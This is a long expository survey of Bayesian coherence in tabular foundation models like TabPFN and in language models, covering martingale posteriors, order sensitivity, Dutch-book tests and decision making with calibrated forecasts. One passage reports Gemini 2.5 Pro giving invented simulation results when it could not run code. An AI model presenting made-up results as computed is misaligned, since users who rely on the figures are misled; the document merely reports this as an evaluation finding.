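Suppose each synthetic table records the weather in an invented town, and the program draws the town's chance of a wet day uniformly between 0 and 1. Among towns whose records begin with three wet days, 80% have a wet fourth day, so the network minimizes its average penalty on these records by forecasting 80%. Laplace's rule gives the same forecast, but here nobody has to write down a uniform prior or apply Bayes' rule.

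The same argument works for any program. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, write the average penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}=C+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here D is the table, x is the new case, q is the network's forecast, and p is the Bayesian forecast for someone whose prior is the program's distribution over processes. C doesn't depend on the network. The KL term measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they agree, so training pushes q towards p. TabPFN's program mixes neural networks that have random weights with structural causal models, which generate columns from one another through random chains of cause and effect.

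Simulating from the trained network can recover its prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a small network on sequences of 0s and 1s with a uniform prior on the share of 1s. When the network generated long sequences without being given any outcomes first, the shares of 1s were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. When they first gave it 32 outcomes, five of them 1s, the shares closely followed the correct posterior, which is centred on about 18%.

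Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for larger networks in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* They built a more realistic prior for which they could still approximate the Bayesian forecast by lengthy simulation, and the network came very close to it. Some error persists, though. When they trained several copies of a small TabICL network on separate synthetic data, pairs of copies gave different answers for 9.1% of test cases. Much more training data reduced this disagreement only to 7.6%. The remaining differences are concentrated in a small share of cases, plausibly those that the training program rarely produces.

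### Indifferent to order, but not a martingale

TabPFN's architecture treats the rows of a table as an unordered set, so shuffling them doesn't change its forecast. That meets the first condition for exchangeability. The second condition is that the next two outcomes must be interchangeable. This condition connects forecasts made from tables of different sizes, and the architecture doesn't enforce it.

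Suppose a network trained on the invented towns matches Laplace's rule, except that after two wet days it forecasts 76% instead of 75%. Its forecasts still depend only on the number of wet and dry days, but this one-point error is enough to break exchangeability, because the network gives wet-wet-dry a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 0.24 = 0.080 and wet-dry-wet a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.083. The error also breaks the martingale property. After one wet day the network forecasts 66.7%, but if the next day is simulated from that forecast, the updated forecasts average 67.3%.

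A network that reached the lowest possible penalty would have neither fault on the tasks it was trained for, but real networks only get close. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026) note in *PFN-TS* that neither TabPFN nor TabICL meets the exact martingale condition. TabPFN's default settings also sharpen its forecasts after training, which turns a 70% forecast into about 72%.

So once its weights and random seed are fixed, TabPFN is certain to reach the lowest grade of coherence, but it only approximates the other two. Even the lowest grade needs a separate rule from the user, because TabPFN forecasts a row's outcome given its other columns but doesn't forecast those columns. Without a rule for them, there is no joint distribution over future rows.

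### One forecast from the network, then a martingale

Two groups have used martingale posteriors to measure the epistemic uncertainty in a TabPFN forecast.

Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, call the network only once, to get its forecast distribution for one new case. They then simulate 50 further outcomes for cases with the same column values. After each one, they update the distribution with a version of Fong and colleagues' rule, which moves a fraction of the probability towards the new value. This rule has the martingale property exactly, and they prove that the simulated distributions converge. Fifty such runs give an interval for a quantity such as the median outcome for such cases.

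The fraction moved at the i-th observation is roughly

$$\left(\frac{2}{i+1}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac12+\frac{2}{1.1d+4},$$

where d is the number of columns. With ten columns, β is about 0.63, and the theoretical limit on the spread falls so slowly that four times as much data narrows it by only 17%. With β = 1, it would halve. Nagler and Rügamer choose the slower rate because flexible learners need a lot of data when there are many columns, and because their estimates are biased. They also enlarge the steps to make up for stopping early.

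In simulations with 50 to 800 rows and up to 20 columns, intervals meant to cover 90% of true values did so approximately, with the worst results around 80% at 50 rows. With β = 1, coverage was far too low. A second test compared the new intervals with the ordinary bootstrap's on eight public data sets, including concrete strength and fish toxicity, with 20% of the rows used for training. For the 90% quantile, coverage with TabPFN ranged from 79% to 99% across the data sets, against 57% to 90% for the bootstrap. With TabICL, the ranges were 72% to 91% and 40% to 81%. Using TabPFN, the new intervals were wider than the bootstrap's on six data sets. On concrete strength, for example, they had an average width of 0.88 and coverage of 86%, against 0.63 and 57% for the bootstrap.

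Fortini, Petrone and colleagues object in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) that the simulation uses TabPFN only for the first forecast. I think the objection is right, in that the result is the posterior of a hybrid rule.

The posterior's width comes from a schedule of steps taken from general statistical theory, regardless of what TabPFN would have learned from more data. When Fortini and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 rows of simulated counts, its 95% intervals shrank to almost nothing and covered the truth 7% of the time. Nagler and Rügamer's convergence proof assumes that the first forecast gives no single value positive probability, and counts violate that assumption.

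### Simulating whole tables

*TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses the network to simulate the outcome of every new row. It copies the row's input columns from a randomly chosen earlier row, then draws the outcome from TabPFN's forecast given the whole table so far. After 500 new rows, it fits an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the completed table and records the coefficients. A hundred runs give a posterior for the coefficients that the same regression would have if it were fitted to the whole population.

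They tested this on 11 synthetic set-ups and 19 based on real data, drawing 100 data sets for each. The rivals were:

- the Bayesian bootstrap, which simulates future rows by copying past ones;
- Fong and colleagues' rule, which they call the copula method;
- a normal approximation centred on the best-fitting coefficients;
- a Bayesian regression that uses that normal approximation as its prior.

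The table gives the lowest and highest coverage in each group, in percent, for regions meant to contain all the true coefficients 95% of the time.

| Set-ups | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula | Normal approximation | Bayesian regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, synthetic (7) | 99–100 | 46–66 | 97–100 | 98–100 | 98–100 |
| Linear, real (9) | 90–100 | 66–95 | 63–100 | 98–100 | 84–100 |
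| Logistic, synthetic (4) | 78–91 | 78–91 | 100 | 96–100 | 52–60 |
| Logistic, real (10) | 87–100 | 68–100 | 100 (8 set-ups) | 88–100 | 9–100 |

The Bayesian regression is a weak baseline. Its prior comes from the same data as its likelihood, so it counts the data twice, and its regions are about half the size of those from the normal approximation. The 9% is therefore weak evidence about a Bayesian analysis with a prior chosen in advance.

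The normal approximation is a more serious competitor, and it covers at least as well as TabMGP in most set-ups. But TabMGP's regions were smaller in 17 of the 19 real set-ups, where Ng and colleagues measure size by adding up the variances of the coefficients. On a data set about wine, TabMGP covered 93% with a size of 11, and the normal approximation covered 91% with a size of 26. On the four synthetic logistic set-ups, TabMGP's regions were too small. TabMGP is also slow, taking 70 to 200 seconds per sample, while Nagler and Rügamer's method takes 5 to 21 seconds for all the test cases in a data set.

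### How much drift is too much?

TabMGP's posterior exists only if the simulated tables converge, which is not guaranteed without the martingale property. The drift is the average change in the forecast at each simulated step. Battiston and Cappello's condition requires bounds on the drift that have a finite sum and apply to all events at once. The weaker quasi-martingale condition lets the bounds differ from event to event.

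Fortini and colleagues weaken the condition again by letting positive and negative drifts cancel. Suppose the drifts in a rain forecast are +1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 percentage points and so on. Their sizes add up to infinity, so both earlier conditions fail, but the running total converges to about 0.69 points. Subtracting the accumulated drift from the forecast leaves a martingale, which converges. If the accumulated drift converges too, so does the forecast.

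With some further conditions, they show that the posterior of the limiting forecast is approximately normal, and that its width can be read from how much the forecast moved as the real data came in. If Δ_k is the change caused by the k-th row, the variance is about

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\Delta_k^2 .$$

For Laplace's rule, Δ_k is the day's forecast error divided by k + 2, so each term is close to a squared error. The squared errors average p(1 − p), so the formula gives p(1 − p)/n without any simulation. This is nearly the usual posterior variance.

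These theorems apply only to networks that meet their conditions. Nobody has proved that TabPFN does, and the experimental evidence is thin. Fortini and colleagues trained two toy networks on sequences of 0s and 1s, where they could calculate the drift exactly. The results for both networks were consistent with the weakest conditions, but neither network met the quasi-martingale condition that the normal approximation would need. An earlier test of the quasi-martingale conditions on TabPFN itself was inconclusive because the simulations were too noisy, and Fortini and colleagues did not test the weaker conditions on it.

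Ng and colleagues checked Battiston and Cappello's condition on TabPFN by extending a table from 100 rows to 1,100. The accumulated drift kept growing, but by then each drift was smaller than the network's numerical precision, so the test couldn't distinguish a real violation from rounding error. They rely instead on a practical check of whether the regression coefficients stop moving away from their starting values, on average. In most of the 30 set-ups, the coefficients did so within 500 simulated rows, and in the slower ones within 1,000. This reasonably supports using the method at that length, but it can't establish that a limit exists, because a forecast that swung back and forth once for every thousandfold increase in data would also look steady.

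### Data unlike the training tables

The real tables of concrete and wine data did not come from the training program, yet TabPFN's intervals covered the true values roughly as often as they should. This is a record in Dawid's sense, and it supports using the method on similar tables. But a theorem guaranteeing the same for any new table would require that the program could generate that table. For lending data, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) similarly limits both Bayesian optimality and calibration to tasks that the training prior adequately captures.

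Hülskamp and colleagues separate three sources of error in a deployed network: the finite size of the table, which would cause error even for a perfect Bayesian; imperfect training; and a mismatch between real tasks and the program that generates the training tasks. Martingale posteriors measure only the first. For a task that the program could never generate, there is no Bayesian forecast for the network to imitate, and it may do well or badly.

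On real data, Nagler and Rügamer counted an interval as correct if it contained the forecast of a second network of the same type, trained on the other 80% of the rows. This test would also miss any bias that both networks shared. Shi and colleagues found that such networks are often biased when the table is small. In one test, they used TabPFN to estimate the effect of a job-training programme on earnings from before the programme began, so the true effect was zero. For one fixed type of person, the estimates ranged from about −$676 to $952, depending on which rows they supplied. On seven real tasks, 95% intervals that ignored the bias covered reference values from much larger samples only 61% to 84% of the time. Adding a margin for bias raised coverage to between 97% and 100%, but the intervals were about twice as wide as the best possible.

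The method based on past movements has particular trouble with cases far from the rows in the table. On two of Fortini and colleagues' classification tests, TabPFN gave nearly equal probabilities to every class in regions without data. Forecasts that stay near 50% hardly move as rows arrive, so the method estimates little epistemic uncertainty there and attributes the rest to noise. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help a search that ought to stay near known cases, but it misleads a user who wants to know where more data would help.

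In all these coverage tests on real data, the new cases came from the same source as the table. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, point out that the programs that generate the training data also draw both from one process, so TabPFN and TabICL can fail without warning when new cases differ. They propose an alarm that briefly retrains the network's last stage to contradict its own forecasts on the new cases while staying accurate on known ones. If it can do both easily, the new cases are probably unlike the old. The rate of false alarms has a proven limit when the settings are fixed in advance. The theorem that the alarm will detect a harmful change covers only extreme changes, and its condition failed on all ten data sets where they checked it. In their experiments, the alarm still did as well as or better than 15 other methods on harmful changes.

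## Language models tested for coherent beliefs

Developers train a language model much as they train TabPFN, by having it predict what comes next, but its training data are human writing rather than the output of a program, and nobody can write down the prior that they imply. People still ask these models for the probability of an illness, an election result or a fall in a share price. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether the answers are consistent with one another.

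### A distribution over text

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these one-step forecasts along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. A model with fixed weights therefore has one joint distribution over texts and reaches the lowest grade of coherence.

A coherent distribution over texts does not make a language model's answers about the world coherent. Suppose a user asks how likely a Democrat is to win the 2028 US presidential election, and the model answers "50%". The model's joint distribution includes the probability that those characters follow that question, but not the probability of the election result itself. A question in a separate chat starts a different text, and the rules of probability do not require the answers in the two texts to be consistent. In *From Prompts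 to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro this question and its opposite in separate chats. It gave 50% to a Democrat and 55% to a candidate who is not a Democrat. One distribution over texts can produce both answers, but they add up to 105%, so someone willing to bet at both probabilities could be made to lose money whoever won.

Reordering data causes the same problem. A list of patients' results may mean the same thing in any order, but each ordering is a different text, and the model may continue it differently.

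### Half a drug trial

Falck and colleagues' 2024 study focuses on the problem of order. In their headache trial, half of the 100 patients take a new drug and half take ibuprofen, and doctors record who is free of symptoms after four hours. After 50 patients, the company puts the results in a language model's prompt and has the model simulate the other 50 by predictive resampling. The company repeats this many times and continues the trial if the new drug does well enough on average. The model learns from the examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

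The company needs the model to have the martingale property. Without it, the forecast for patient 51 changes, on average, if the model first invents patients 52 to 100. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination" because the model has altered its forecast using only data it made up.

They checked two consequences of the property. The average simulated outcome should be the same at every position, and the outcomes that follow a simulated 1 should have the same average whether they come immediately or several places later. The 80/20 rule for the weather, started from 50%, passes the first check but fails the second. Half the simulated days are wet at every position, but the day after a simulated wet day is wet with probability 80%, and the day after that with probability 68%.

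The models dated from 2020 to 2023: Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The simplest data were 50 random 0s and 1s, with a 30%, 50% or 70% probability of a 1. When the models simulated 25 further outcomes, most stayed within the range that a Bayesian model with a uniform prior would produce, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they simulated 100, more models fell outside the range.

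With 100 normally distributed readings and 50 simulated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues also wrote a medical version in words, in which 70% of patients with a symptom had a disease, compared with 30% of those without the symptom. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it after reading 80 cases. GPT-3 did better on the 0s and 1s than its two successors, possibly because OpenAI had trained the later models to follow instructions.

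The spread of the martingale posterior should also shrink at a known rate as the model sees more data, but for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly. GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few outcomes.

### What a failed test rules out

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence counts against the models being Bayesians who are sure that the order of the data carries no information. A Bayesian with any doubt about this also fails their test. Suppose she has seen a long list of 0s and 1s, half of them 1s, that ends in a 1. She is 90% sure that tosses of a fair coin produced it, and gives 10% to a process that repeats the previous outcome 80% of the time. Her forecast of a 1 is 53% for the next place and 51.8% for the place after. She follows Bayes' rule exactly, but she lacks the martingale property because the two forecasts differ.

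There is good reason to doubt that order is irrelevant to a model trained on human writing, because order matters in almost everything people write. Even if a prompt contains only a list of digits, the digits may follow a trend, or someone may have typed them and tried to make them look random. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) states formally that de Finetti's theorem applies to a language model only if its continuations are exchangeable, and it treats exchangeability as the simplest member of a wider class.

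Sampling settings can also cause a failure. Many systems draw tokens at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier by raising each probability to a power above 1 and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.7, a 60% forecast becomes 64%. Laplace's rule forecasts 60% after two wet days in three. Simulating the next day at that temperature raises the average updated forecast to 60.7%, and the drift continues with each simulated day. Laplace's rule is exactly Bayesian, so the violation comes entirely from the sampler.

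As Falck and colleagues recognise, failures on long simulations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, 22% of 25-step simulations and 63% of 100-step simulations will contain at least one lapse. They therefore relied mainly on short simulations and removed outliers before computing their statistics.

None of this helps the drug company, which knows from the design of the trial that order is irrelevant. Whatever the cause, the model's forecasts are inconsistent with that. The tests show only that these models, prompted in this way, did not forecast like a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable. Passing the martingale test would not show that a model is a sensible Bayesian either, since the constant-step learner has the martingale property and expects every town to end up with endless rain or endless drought.

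Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, and calculate how much it worsens the logarithmic score. They prove that the expected excess penalty from using one arbitrary order equals the excess penalty of the forecast averaged over all orders plus the added penalty from not averaging. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 70%, and the model gives 60% under half the orders and 80% under the rest. The averaged forecast matches the Bayesian one, but using a single order adds about 0.036 bits to the expected penalty per case. That is small beside the 0.88 bits that even the ideal forecaster expects to lose. For the drug company, however, a forecast that moves by 20 points when someone shuffles the patients is a serious fault.

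Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model from Alibaba. After 256 random 0s and 1s, and with a 1% share of uniform guessing mixed in, the excess penalty was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. The smaller model's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average. A Bayesian's standard deviation after 256 outcomes is only about three points, so the smaller model used the data poorly.

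### Moving the right way, but not far enough

Another approach is to examine a single update. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used this rule to define the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In one of their ten categories, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". From separate runs of the model, they obtained the probability of each author before and after the sentence, and the probability of the sentence given each author. The coefficient is the correlation, across 6,460 such comparisons, between the actual change in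 log odds and the change Bayes' rule requires.

The table shows the smallest and largest models listed in each of five families. The slope measures how far the odds moved for each unit of change that Bayes' rule required, and it should be 1.

| Family (release) | Parameters, billions | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia (2023) | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
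| Falcon 3 (2024) | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Larger models did better in every family, and across all the models the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of size. But these were small models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the trend is weak evidence about the systems people consult.

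The slopes suggest that the models update too little, which the correlation coefficient cannot show because it ignores scale. A model could reach a coefficient of 1 while always moving half as far as it should. If a sentence is four times as probable from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, the odds should quadruple, but with a slope of 0.48 they only about double. This resembles tempered Bayesian updating with a power of about one half, except that nobody set the power deliberately. Noise in the measured likelihoods also flattens the slope, so it may explain part of the shortfall. Imran and colleagues suspect that the wording of the evidence, to which the models assigned low probability, also contributes.

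In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tracked the coefficient through long games, using larger models trained as assistants: Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (2025). In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent of one of two types. Suppose one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A should then double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15.

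Sobotka and colleagues asked the model to state its beliefs and also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the opponent's type from the network's internal activity. The probe's beliefs started much closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones, but both got worse as the game went on. The probe's coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 in this game, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. Llama's updates were about the right size early on but later became too small.

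Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe to guess the opponent's type as accurately as possible, so part of the incoherence may come from the probe rather than the model. The decline in the stated beliefs doesn't depend on the probe, though these beliefs started from a lower level.

### Sure losses across chats

Betting tests need no simulated outcomes and no assumption about order. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a company's shares and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Each model answered 14 such questions, each in a separate session, for each of 100 combinations of company and date from late 2025. Andrews and Sarkar then used a standard optimisation method to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

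In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 81.67% to either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bettor gains about 0.011, whatever the price does, by buying a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range.

This profit is also the smallest margin by which someone could adjust every forecast to make the whole set coherent. The most coherent model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 2025, averaged 0.002, so moving its forecasts by about 0.2 percentage points would have made them coherent. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, or about 20 points.

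Andrews and Sarkar also found that coherence worsened when the prompt added a news headline, linked two companies in one question, or told the model to start from the frequencies of past returns. Irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B (2026) and Qwen 2.5 32B (2024) on questions about politics, business and other news. The test had 30 sets of questions, ten of each kind: an event and its opposite, a series of nested events, and two wordings of the same event. Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 at some point in 2026 and a 90% chance that they would close below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150. It gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance of no such event. Someone who bought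 bets on both at those prices, each paying 1 if it won, would lose 0.23 whatever happened.

When the models answered related questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets were open to a sure loss for almost every model and kind of question. When they answered the questions within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

The high rate across chats is partly due to how Filbry and colleagues counted. They sampled answers at random and counted any discrepancy, however small, so a model that gave a claim 35% in one chat and its opposite 64% in another would fail. By that standard gpt-oss-120B would also fail often, though it is within a fraction of a percentage point of coherence. But the examples above are off by five to 23 points, far too much for rounding to explain.

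The low rate within one chat also calls for caution, because a model that can see its own 35% can answer 65% to the opposite question by subtraction. If the chat had begun with the opposite question, the model might have answered 88% and then 12%. Each chat would be coherent, but a bettor who dealt with both would still win. Filbry and colleagues recommend that a system keep an explicit record of its current probabilities and carry it from one conversation to the next.

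How far a model's answers should agree across separate chats is debatable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests assigning the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, and testing coherence within that role. This approach seems fair if the user has asked the model to play different characters, but it doesn't excuse inconsistent answers when the same user asks the same assistant about the same election on two different days. Incoherent answers may still be sincere, in that they match the beliefs the system acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution.

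### Calculating a posterior in words

Filbry and colleagues also gave models a problem with an explicit prior and likelihoods. They invented proteins, described the distribution of each protein's properties, and reported the result of a measurement. In one case, four proteins were equally likely before the measurement, and the correct posterior probabilities were 96.7% for one and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to answer immediately. When it could write out its reasoning first, it matched the correct figures exactly.

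A harder version had no closed-form answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and proposed a suitable method, random simulation, but had no way to run one. Instead it reported invented results, including a probability of 85% for a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation, and all four of its probabilities were within about 1.5 percentage points of the reference values.

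So a system can compute a Bayesian posterior even though its immediate forecasts are not Bayesian. But here the prompt supplied everything needed for the calculation. In a guessing game about animals, the model had to judge the likelihoods itself. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4's updates stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten questions.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence, because it can entrench an opinion. The *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by regressing the change in a model's probability on its starting value. If probabilities that start at 70% tend to end higher, and those that start at 30% tend to end lower, the reasoning is reinforcing the model's first answer. The test doesn't require exchangeability, because it keeps the question fixed. Any coherent forecaster expects his probability for one event to stay the same on average, whatever order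 the evidence comes in.

### Training a model to agree with itself

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues applied the martingale test, previously used on random digits, to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and OLMo 3 7B (2025) to answer the same question many times in a row, and they read the probability of each option directly from the network. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

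They describe the settled distribution as the model's true belief, which is hard to accept. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama chose the right option 78% of the time when asked in the normal way, but only 50% of the time once its answers had drifted to the settled distribution. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first collected five answers in the normal way and put them in the prompt.

Their other remedy was to fine-tune each model so that its forecast for an early answer matched its average forecast for an answer a few places later. This greatly reduced the drift on all three benchmarks, including two that were not used in the fine-tuning. A model that always repeats its first answer would also have no drift, so the remedy needs a separate check on accuracy, which stayed about the same in these experiments.

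*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against a second system that searches for bets the model is sure to lose, so that the model learns to remove the inconsistencies a bettor could exploit. The paper contrasts this with checking a fixed list of relations among questions.

A third repair is to train the model on correct Bayesian answers. In a task by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which one the user preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, on the user's actual choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian who had seen only the earlier rounds. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the copy trained on Bayesian recommendations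 agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, against 69% for the other copy and 33% for random guessing. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy.

A plausible reason is that the user's choice in an early round reflects preferences that nobody could yet infer, while the Bayesian recommendation is the best guess from the available evidence. The method only works where someone can specify the ideal Bayesian model, including a prior over users' preferences. The fine-tuned model inherits that prior, including any flaws.

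### Coherent and miscalibrated

None of the tests above compares probabilities with what happened. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In their data, the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But large differences in coherence corresponded to small differences in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across models, while the average Brier score ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

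The repeated-answer experiments show that a model can come closer to having the martingale property while its calibration gets worse. On the commonsense questions, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 11 points when it answered normally and 13 points under repeated answering. Adding five initial answers reduced the drift but widened the gap to 20 points, and only fine-tuning combined with the five answers brought it down to 7. On a general-knowledge benchmark, repeated answering with five initial answers cut the gap from 25 points to 13. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that having the martingale property, which they regard as necessary for valid Bayesian inference, does not guarantee good calibration. Calibration doesn't strictly need the property either, since correct forecasts of weather in which rain follows rain would lack it.

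A model can update in a reasonable direction and still become less accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems and asked for an answer and a confidence. With no help, its average confidence was 74% and it got 8% right. After it read misleading reasoning, its confidence rose to 93% and its accuracy fell to 2%. A Bayesian who trusted the reasoning would also have become more confident, so the increase would not necessarily fail a test of coherence. GPT-4o lowered its confidence slightly when it read such reasoning, from 92% to 88%, but got only 17% of the problems right.

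### Answers in sentences

Most of what language models write contains no probabilities. A correct answer can be phrased in thousands of ways, so the probability a model assigns to one exact sentence is tiny and mostly reflects wording. Earlier methods grouped responses that imply one another. But when a model is certain of an answer and varies the supporting facts, no response implies another, and these methods wrongly treat the model as uncertain.

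Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, define a model's uncertainty using a measure, supplied by the user, of how well one response would serve if another were the true one. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and seven responses name Paris and three name Lyon, all in different words. If only the city matters, the best response names Paris, with an expected value of 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the model's uncertainty for this purpose. If the model is calibrated, its responses to all the questions where it expects a value of 0.7 should average 0.7 when a judge compares them with the true answers.

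They also define epistemic uncertainty without asking the model about it. The model generates further examples with answers, adds them to the prompt, and responds again. Epistemic uncertainty is the average fall in expected loss. Suppose the prompt shows a few customer messages sorted into two unexplained categories, and the model is split evenly on a new one. If one more generated label would make it certain of one category or the other, the whole expected loss of 0.5 is epistemic, and a real label would be worth paying for. If generated labels don't change its prediction, more examples are unlikely to help.

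This applies the idea behind the martingale posterior to the user's own measure of loss, and it has the same problem of drift. Wang and Holmes cite Falck and colleagues' results as support for keeping the simulations short. Wang and Holmes don't require the model to be strictly Bayesian, because a non-Bayesian model may approximate the user's opinion better than any available Bayesian model. In their experiments, the resulting measure was a promising guide to which queries should get more examples.

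## Agents that act on their own uncertainty

An agent is a person or program that chooses actions using its own forecasts. Coherent probabilities protect an agent from a sure loss, but it can still lose more than it needs to, in ways that depend on what is wrong with the probabilities.

### Miscalibrated forecasts

Suppose a market trader can cover her stall for £25 a day. Rain on an uncovered stall ruins £100 of stock, so covering it pays when the chance of rain is above 25%. She covers it on days with a 30% forecast. If it rains on only 20% of those days, leaving the stall open would have cost £20 a day on average, so she wastes £5 a day. A forecast of 90% on days with a true frequency of 40% is a much larger error, but it costs her nothing because she should cover the stall either way.

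If the forecasts are fully calibrated, the trader can act on them as if they were true, and no other policy that uses only the forecasts will do better on average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof. It rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, so the average cost of each action over those days is what she calculated from the forecast. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell those days apart, so the action with the lowest calculated cost is the best choice for the group as a whole. The same reasoning works for every other forecast value and for any costs.

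The restriction to policies that see only the forecast is serious. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman pointed out in a 2024 blog post that people often keep a human expert involved because the expert may know something the model doesn't. Suppose the barometer is falling on half of the days with a 30% forecast, and it rains on 50% of those days and 10% of the others. A trader who also looks at the barometer pays £17.50 a day on average, while one who uses only the calibrated forecast pays £25.

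A second calibrated forecast can also supply the missing information. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example in which one expert puts the chance of rain at 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. Another puts it at 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of the days in the first third. That accounts for all the rain that the first expert's 1/3 allows, so the middle third must be dry. A trader who follows either expert alone covers her stall every day, but one who combines them can leave it open for the middle third. Most pairs of calibrated forecasts don't determine the chances this precisely. In those cases, Guo and colleagues choose the policy that does best against the least favourable chances that fit both experts' calibration.

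### Partly calibrated forecasts

Full calibration is hard when the outcome has many possible values, because the data needed grows exponentially with the number of values. Forecasters often have a weaker guarantee, such as being right on average over all days.

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and the trader knows only that it rains on 30% of days overall. If she takes the forecasts at face value and they are right, she pays £17.50 a day on average. But the guarantee would also hold if it rained on 60% of the "10%" days and never on the "50%" days, and then she would pay £42.50 a day on average.

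Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, propose choosing the policy with the best average result in the worst case that the guarantee allows. Here the trader should cover the stall every day for £25. No policy guarantees a lower cost, because it might rain on 30% of both kinds of day. If the forecaster is calibrated within ranges, the agent should act on the average forecast in each range. For example, if the forecasts between 20% and 40% average 30%, the trader covers her stall even when the forecast is 22%.

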